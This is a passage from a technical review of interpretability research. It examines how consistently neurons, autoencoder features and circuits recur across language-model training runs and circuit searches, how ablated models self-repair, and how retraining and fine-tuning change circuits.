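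Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The result needs checking against random groups of equal size before anyone treats it as evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on the universal neurons.

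Two runs could have more in common than the low percentage suggests, because superposition allows them to share a feature without sharing a single neuron. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features, but they add variation of their own.

### Features that change although the model does not

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on a single model's activations, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. The learned features differed substantially. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

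Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of one fixed GPT-2 model, using the same activations in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature that reappeared in 76 of the 95 other autoencoders would have a reappearance rate of 76/95, or 0.8.

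The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with a rate of 0.05 or less. The unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% compared with 0.44%) and more often responded to superficial properties of the text. For example, automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. Even removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less harm to the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions.

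The unstable share of features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training did not eliminate it. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference. The main experiment used a design that keeps exactly the 64 most active features for each token. In an older design that penalizes activity, fewer than 1% of features were unstable and about 76% to 81% were stable, but it explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design.

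In a control experiment, autoencoders trained on the activations of an untrained GPT-2 had few stable features, yet an automatic system could still write plausible explanations for many of the features they found. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, so measuring whether features reappear is useful.

#### Different axes for the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are more than noise, because the directions that were unstable in one dictionary spanned much the same subspace as those unstable in another. An autoencoder may find the right region of activation space but divide it up differently each time.

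One test of this explanation used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well.

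The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but the researchers do not claim that it produces all of them. GPT-2 is also much less clear-cut than the plane. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the full 768. If two dictionaries share a subspace this large, we can infer little from that about what any one feature represents.

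#### Larger dictionaries and different data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover progressively more of them, starting with the most common. They tested autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 reappeared in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

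These results are compatible with the instability in GPT-2, where the features that recurred were also the more frequently active ones. Together, the findings suggest that autoencoders find common features fairly reliably and rare ones unreliably. This matters for safety because a dangerous behavior might depend on a feature that is rarely active. Both studies kept the language model fixed, so they did not test whether the model's own features would recur if it were retrained.

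### Features when the model itself changes

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared the features of nine separately trained Pythia-70m models. He trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of one run and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. He scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative, or worse than guessing the average, in most layers.

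McCann then fitted a rotation to undo the difference between the runs. With the activations of the two runs on the same text as the rows of A₁ and A₂, he chose the rotation R that minimizes

‖A₂R − A₁‖

After this single correction, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if nothing in training favors a particular orientation. McCann concludes that separately trained models compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

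Good reconstruction is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In a smaller network in the same paper, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. So a rotation that aligns the activations' main directions of variation could restore reconstruction even if the individual features did not match.

A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. Before the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. Afterward it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation explains a good part of the difference between runs, but not all of it.

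Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each run, middle-layer features matched their closest counterparts in the other run's dictionary with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, without any correction. If a random rotation separated the two runs, their features should point in unrelated directions, and the best match by chance would be about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, but McCann does not test this.

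#### Matching activations without matching components

The smaller network had 104,448 parameters and learned to track nested brackets. McCann trained five copies that shared fixed input and output weights, then searched for the reordering and rotation that best aligned the rest of their weights. Three of the four copies he compared with the original behaved almost identically to it. But the effects of ablating components in the original correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.69) with the effects of ablating their counterparts.

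This result is based on only ten components, and the search may have missed a better alignment. Still, it suggests that two networks can behave alike while relying on corresponding parts to different degrees. Someone inspecting these networks therefore cannot safely assume that a component that matters in one run matters equally in the next.

### A recurring map of a whole model

At the coarsest level, researchers have compared how entire models respond to different kinds of text. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) drew inspiration from how biologists use gene activity to follow a developing embryo. Their model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs.

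The researchers estimated a number called a susceptibility for each head and each token in a text. It describes what happens to the prediction of that token when small changes to the head's weights make the model worse overall. The head normally supports the prediction if these changes tend to make the token less likely, and suppresses it if they tend to make the token more likely. Each token has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and a method called UMAP places tokens with similar lists close together on a map.

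The map of the fully trained model was long and thin, with separate stripes for word beginnings, word endings, numbers and other kinds of token. Early in training, these kinds of token were mixed together. The shape thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the model was developing its induction circuit, which predicts repeated sequences (after "the cat" has appeared once, for example, it raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the"). The researchers also found a structure they had not been looking for, a separate fin of spaces that followed other spaces, arranged by how many had come before.

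Wang and colleagues trained the model four times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The four maps looked much the same, even though the heads that handled tasks such as induction differed from run to run. They describe this similarity as a universal body plan.

Some of this agreement comes from the method itself. Swapping two heads reorders the 16 numbers in the same way for every token. The distances between tokens stay the same, so the map cannot show which head does what. The maps also depend mainly on one dimension, which accounts for 95% of the variation and reflects whether the heads as a whole support or suppress a token. Only the remaining 5% can reflect a division of labor between heads. UMAP can also distort distances, and the researchers mention that the fin is probably prominent because of how their model splits text into tokens.

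As in the cortex, a coarse arrangement recurs across training runs while the underlying parts vary. However, this map arranges tokens rather than parts of the network, so it would not help someone find the induction heads in a new run.

### Recurrence by level and model size

The largest model retrained in these experiments has 410 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the largest one in the study of four domains, so it is unknown whether the parts of much larger models recur more or less reliably. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads agreed more closely between larger models, but this result concerns only one simple behavior.

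| Level | What the researchers retrained | Model size (parameters) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Model | 7 to 124 million | Close matches in early and late layers, weaker in the middle (0.70 in the weakest layer of one model) | Bali and colleagues |
| Previous-token heads | Model | 14 to 410 million | Timing recurs, position varies | Trott |
| Heads that attend to clarifying words | Model | 14 million | Timing recurs, position is layer 3 or 4 | Rivière and Trott |
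| MLP neurons | Model | 124 million | 5.7% have a close counterpart in another run | Nandan and colleagues |
| Autoencoder features | Model | 70 million | 15% to 51% respond similarly after a fitted rotation | *Polymorphism Is Rotation* |
| Map of token types | Model | 3 million | Similar in four runs, with different heads doing the work | Wang and colleagues |
| Autoencoder features | Autoencoder only | 124 million | 52% almost always reappear, 10% almost never | Gerasimov and colleagues |
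| Autoencoder features | Autoencoder only, at different sizes | 8 billion for one model, undisclosed for the other | About 70% of features in a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones | Peng and colleagues |

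## Whether a discovered circuit identifies a unique mechanism

Repeating a circuit search on a single network with different prompts or settings can produce different circuits, so finding different circuits in networks from two training runs does not prove that the networks differ. The results may vary because the network contains several parts that can do the same job, because the evidence fits several explanations equally well, or because the search is noisy.

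### Degeneracy, redundancy and non-identifiability

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples from across biology in a 2001 review. The classic example is the genetic code, in which several different codons specify the same amino acid. Redundancy, in the engineering sense, means having identical copies. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* calls a boat with two engines redundant and one with sails and oars degenerate. *Networked buffering* adds that degenerate parts overlap only partly in what they can do. In the boat example, oars still work when there is no wind.

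Nervous systems can be degenerate too. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks from the neuroscientist Eve Marder's work that produce the same rhythm with completely different ion channels and synapses. Recordings from real animals also showed the same rhythm despite structural differences between individuals.

An explanation of a network is non-identifiable when the evidence, even in unlimited amounts, fits another explanation equally well. This can happen without degeneracy or redundancy, which are properties of the network itself. For example, one neuron's activity may fit two different accounts of what it computes. A degenerate network can also have a single correct description, such as "either of these two parts is enough".

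### Two paths to one output

Suppose a network has to pass on a signal that is either 0 or 1. Paths A and B each carry a copy, and the output is 1 if at least one path delivers a 1.

| Paths left in place | Output when the signal is 1 | Output when the signal is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A pruning method tests connections one at a time and deletes those that make no difference. Suppose a network has two connections, A and B, and either one is enough to produce its output. If the method tests A first, it deletes A and then has to keep B, so the circuit is B. If it tests B first, the circuit is A. Both circuits reproduce the network's output perfectly, but they share no connections.

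Real pruning methods use a threshold, so a small difference between two sets of prompts can reverse which connection they keep. ACDC, a common method, deletes a connection if the model's output then differs from the original by less than a set amount. Suppose that amount is 0.010 and ACDC tests connection A before connection B. If deleting A changes the output by 0.009 on one set of prompts, ACDC deletes A and keeps B. If deleting A changes the output by 0.011 on another set, ACDC keeps A and may then delete B.

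Each diagram correctly shows a path that is sufficient, but the network may not depend on that path. To find the full description, a researcher has to remove A alone, B alone, and then both together.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can check every candidate mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

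Eighty-five circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. An interpretation of a circuit assigns each neuron a logic gate that fits its activity. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

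The number of circuits is probably inflated, because a perfect circuit with a harmless extra connection seems to count as a new one. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because two different algorithms passed a demanding causal test in the same network, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers had at most three neurons each, so the result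 is weak evidence about models with thousands of neurons per layer.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or adjust a network's behavior may likewise accept any explanation that works. But a safety inspector may need to know what the network actually computes, since two explanations that agree on every tested input could disagree on a new one.

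### How much circuits vary in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to check every circuit, so researchers repeat the search and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, so it needs a margin of error.

The exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied a lot between individual prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, which most circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model and some from the approximation.

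They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 resampled sets of prompts for each task. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new prompts from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase average leaves out one of the three tasks. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. This may be partly because a resampled set is less varied, since it repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals.

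Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. On a task about picking a later year, two versions of the method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one of the Llama models. Their overlap was

3 / (28 + 10 − 3) = 0.086

so they shared only three connections, although each agreed with the full model on about 80% of prompts. This is more informative than the even lower overlap of 0.07 on the task of choosing between two names. The circuits for that task had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they weren't good explanations to begin with.

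Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, since more data or a better approximation might remove some of the variation. Overlap also measures only whether two circuits share the same connections. In the two-path example, circuits with zero overlap did exactly the same thing.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what differently built circuits do by varying only how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They ran three circuit searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

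Most of the apparent difference between the models' circuits for rare and common words came from variation between searches. Circuits found in different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.763 in the smallest model and 0.366 in the largest. Repeated searches within a single band produced circuits that overlapped only slightly more, at 0.795 and 0.385.

To see whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others:

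transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the original condition and 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The lowest ratio was 0.81, in the smallest model.

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those that appeared in all five did much worse, recovering only 14% in the largest model. We would expect this if many connections are interchangeable, because each search would keep a different selection of them and few would appear in all five conditions. In the two-path example, circuits A and B do not overlap at all.

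The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer matched the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best late in the network, in the last layer for two of those models, and by that point the activation may mostly encode the answer. The result shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but they could still compute it differently.

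Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Six models learned both rules and clearly used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In these models, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06). The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this different, but it might miss a subtler division in an ordinary language model.

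A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 for word sets matched by length. Only one of the five models had a statistically significant advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the words used to find the circuit.

None of this proves that the Pythia models are degenerate. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it established that the search is noisy and that different small circuits can work equally well, but not that the model contains several independent pathways. One of their results suggests that it has no complete backup pathway. When they disabled a circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. In the two-path example, disabling B would have left A working. More likely, the circuits share some essential connections and differ in the interchangeable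 ones.

### When analysts choose different settings

Mahale (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using circuits would document the same thing.

The experiment studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. It varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to ablate connections and how to score the result, using only options from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections.

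A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior arises and how many components take part. The two most common statements were that many components in the early layers are responsible (41% of circuits) and that a few components in the late layers are (28%). The statements differed for 73% of pairs. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring metric, which was the most influential choice, reduced this only to 59%.

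Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, and only by whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches find something real, but less than one would hope.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were functionally interchangeable, as those in Pythia seemed to be. Two circuits agreed on average about 60% of the time on whether they got a prompt right. To correct for chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

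κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two circuits are each right on a random 80% of prompts, they will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time by chance, and κ will be 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. The circuits in GPT-2 small had a κ of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
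|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven kinds of analytic choice |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Choosing between two names |
| Circuit performance | At least 80% of the model's accuracy above 70 million parameters | Average accuracy from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest |
| Test of function | Whether connections found in one condition help in others | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right more often than chance |

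The two results are compatible. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. If "correct" means preferring the right name to the wrong one, an accuracy of 51% is about what guessing would give. Circuits that cannot do the task will make unrelated errors, so their low κ is weak evidence about mechanisms. Agreement rose to 92% for the largest circuits, similar to the 78% to 93% in the larger Pythia models, but κ stayed low because two circuits that are nearly always right would agree most of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The low κ shows that these circuits make mostly unrelated errors, not that they reach their right answers in different ways.

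Some of the choices also change what is being tested. Replacing an activation with its average is a different test from replacing it with an activation from another prompt, so two circuits can both be right, each for its own test. In their study of XOR, Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and met the same criteria. Mahale's result is still a serious problem for audits, because a regulator who receives one statement cannot know that an equally competent analyst would have submitted the opposite. But the result comes from a single model and task, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

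### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make the search itself more stable. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the example data, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit with each subset.
3. Keep a part of the network if significantly more than a share τ of the searches include it. Reject it if significantly more than τ leave it out. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the final circuit.

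The procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, nobody can reverse the majority vote on a kept or rejected part by adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In the main experiments on images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. These values give a limit of 1.17 changes, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. Anani and colleagues' proof covers only the majority vote, although they describe the whole circuit as unchanged within this limit. A part that just passed the threshold could still fall below it after one change and drop out of the circuit.

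In GPT-2 small, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The researchers achieved this by setting p to 0.99, so a typical search used only about one prompt. The certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the standard ones and were as accurate on the original tasks, which is good evidence that many of the standard circuits' connections were unnecessary.

The results for images are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%. On this test, certified circuits in the network ResNet-101 were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for standard circuits and 78% for the whole network.

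Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds determined only which examples the procedure deleted. Every run used the same pretrained network, so the result does not show that a network retrained from a different seed would contain the same circuit.

Stability doesn't imply uniqueness either. Suppose the output needs either path A or path B, but not both. If a search always tests A before B, every subset yields B, and the procedure certifies B and rejects A. If half the subsets yield A and half yield B, the procedure abstains on both, and the certified circuit contains neither path. The guarantee also assumes a fixed search method with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover the disagreements that Mahale found.

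### What a single circuit diagram supports

A good circuit diagram shows that a set of connections is enough to produce most of a behavior on the tested prompts when the rest of the network's activations are replaced in a particular way. The model may still use other connections when it runs normally, and a different set might work as well.

Repeating the search helps separate stable connections from accidental ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most searches find. This takes a lot of compute. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the largest model was tiny by current standards.

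Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. But overlap alone is a poor criterion. On the copying task, no Pythia model reached an average of 0.8, even for repeated searches within one frequency band, yet the circuits from those searches performed about equally well on one another's test prompts. Testing each circuit on inputs that the search did not use is more informative. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues' test of whether one grammar task's circuit could perform another task is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the low overlap they found between the circuits.

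A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections shared by all five conditions in the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy from about 12% to 97%. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connections, so it measures much more accurately what the circuit explains.

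These checks cannot show whether a model has alternative pathways. To test for them, researchers would need to disable several candidate circuits separately and then together. If the behavior persists when either of two circuits is disabled but not when both are, each can compensate for the loss of the other, and a diagram of only one would be misleading.

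## How trained networks respond to damage and further training

When researchers ablate the main heads for the name task in GPT-2 small, the backup heads compensate while the model is still processing the same prompt. No weights change, so the network has not learned anything. A network that keeps training can also compensate by adjusting its weights. Immediate compensation distorts an inspector's measurements of what a part does, and learned compensation can make a once-accurate description of the network out of date.

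### Self-repair with fixed weights

Researchers call the immediate kind self-repair and measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the head and let all later components respond. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the later components have made up the other 0.3.

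McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. One early explanation was that networks learn to keep backups because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

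Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes even improved the prediction. They also found an unexpected cause, the normalization of the residual stream just before the model calculates the logits. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number (S′ instead of S), which amplifies everything that remains:

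change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

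Another cause is erasure, in which later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda mention, without having tested it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair. If so, ablation should be more reliable for these heads.

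### How much an ablation can hide

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much self-repair hides the effect of damage on the name task. They removed the three heads that normally supply the name, first with eight known backup heads free to respond, then with those backups held at their normal output.

| Intervention in GPT-2 small | Margin for the correct name (logits) | Loss |
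|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | |
| Remove the three main heads | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Remove them and hold the backups at their normal output | About 1.72 | About 0.85 |

The ordinary ablation caused only about a third of the loss that occurred when the backups could not respond. In the ordinary ablation, the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately did in total.

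To find backups that an ordinary ablation would miss, Gong and colleagues ablated each head outside the main group twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They then ranked these heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew. This ranking distinguished the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which circuit is missing.

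The method requires researchers to already know the main heads, and the evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with measured repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many "backup" components are active all along and oppose the main signal, rather than waiting for another component to fail. Ablation removes the signal they were opposing, which makes them appear to compensate for the damage.

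They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers gradually reduced these neurons' signal from normal (λ = 1) to none (λ = 0), and then reversed it (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer:

E(λ) = a + γλ

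Here a is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to them. A hypothetical unit with a = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. Its contribution changes in a straight line as the signal weakens, whereas a real backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. A researcher who measured only the two endpoints might mistake this unit for a backup that had switched on.

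The measured responses were nearly linear. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. This is good evidence that some apparent repair is the release of opposition that already existed. But the researchers chose units whose output weights favored words for truth or falsity, so 52 out of 68 does not estimate how common counterweights are in a whole network.

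Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could examine fit the formula, all as counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' results, in which the backups also responded more strongly when more of the main heads were missing. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text, so the two figures do not conflict.

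Self-repair in a network most resembles the new responses that appeared immediately after researchers cut a monkey's median nerve, because both depend on existing connections. But the monkeys' neurons continued to change for months. A network with fixed weights has no such recovery period, so its response to a prompt does not depend on how many prompts it has already processed.

### Relearning a removed concept

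A damaged network can recover with further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers removed the neurons that two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, relied on most to recognize named entities, such as people and places. Performance collapsed, and the researchers then retrained both models. DistilBERT's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was within 0.022 of its original value after two passes through the training data and matched or exceeded it within eight. The removed concepts had reappeared in remaining neurons in earlier layers.

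Deleting neurons is therefore a poor way to remove a dangerous ability from a model that others can retrain. However, the experiment does not show that the ability remained hidden in the damaged network, because retraining taught the same task again. Comparing how fast the damaged network recovers with how fast an undamaged network first learns the task would help to distinguish relearning from new learning.

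The closest parallel in the brain to retraining a damaged network is the recovery of monkeys that lost the hand region of motor cortex and came to depend on premotor cortex. But the premotor cortex already contained a map of the hand, while retraining can adjust all of a network's remaining weights using thousands of correct answers.

### Whether fine-tuning builds new circuits

Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve it, not to repair damage, and the new training may leave its circuits in place. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined a language model before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The training greatly improved the model's ability to track objects, for example, to identify which of several boxes contains a coin. The same circuit performed this task in both versions, and each group of attention heads kept its role. The fine-tuned circuit had better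 information about the correct object's position, which helped it retrieve the answer.

Fine-tuning on other tasks changes the circuit more. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added components mainly in the middle and later layers, and that connections changed most in the middle layers. The earliest layers hardly changed. The circuit included only the top 5% of connections by estimated importance, so a small change in a connection's score could add it to the circuit or remove it. The number of changed connections therefore doesn't show how much the computation changed.

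A more drastic kind of training changes how a model generates text. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Developers can train it further to become a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models of about 7 billion parameters with their converted versions: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA.

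The researchers tested four tasks. A model can solve two of them, choosing a name and picking a later year, from the preceding text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing passage. For each task, the researchers used 500 prompts that both models in a pair got right and compared the 1,000 connections with the highest estimated importance in each model. The average layer in the table is weighted by importance.

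| Task | Pair | Overlap (Jaccard) | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
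| Infilling | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means the two models share about 324 of their top 1,000 connections, while 0.008 means only about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old computation when a task can still be solved from left to right. The changes in depth support this well. On the two tasks that depend on the whole sequence, the important connections moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. The overlaps are weaker evidence, because Qwen2.5 and Dream shared more connections for infilling than for names. Some of the difference may also come from the search, since repeated searches on a single model can find different connections.

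The connections that Qwen2.5 and Dream share seem to matter for the name task. Cutting them lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while cutting the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. The diffusion models' components were also less specialized, with evidence for an answer spread more evenly over many of them. This would make a circuit harder to describe part by part, even if the model gave the same answers.

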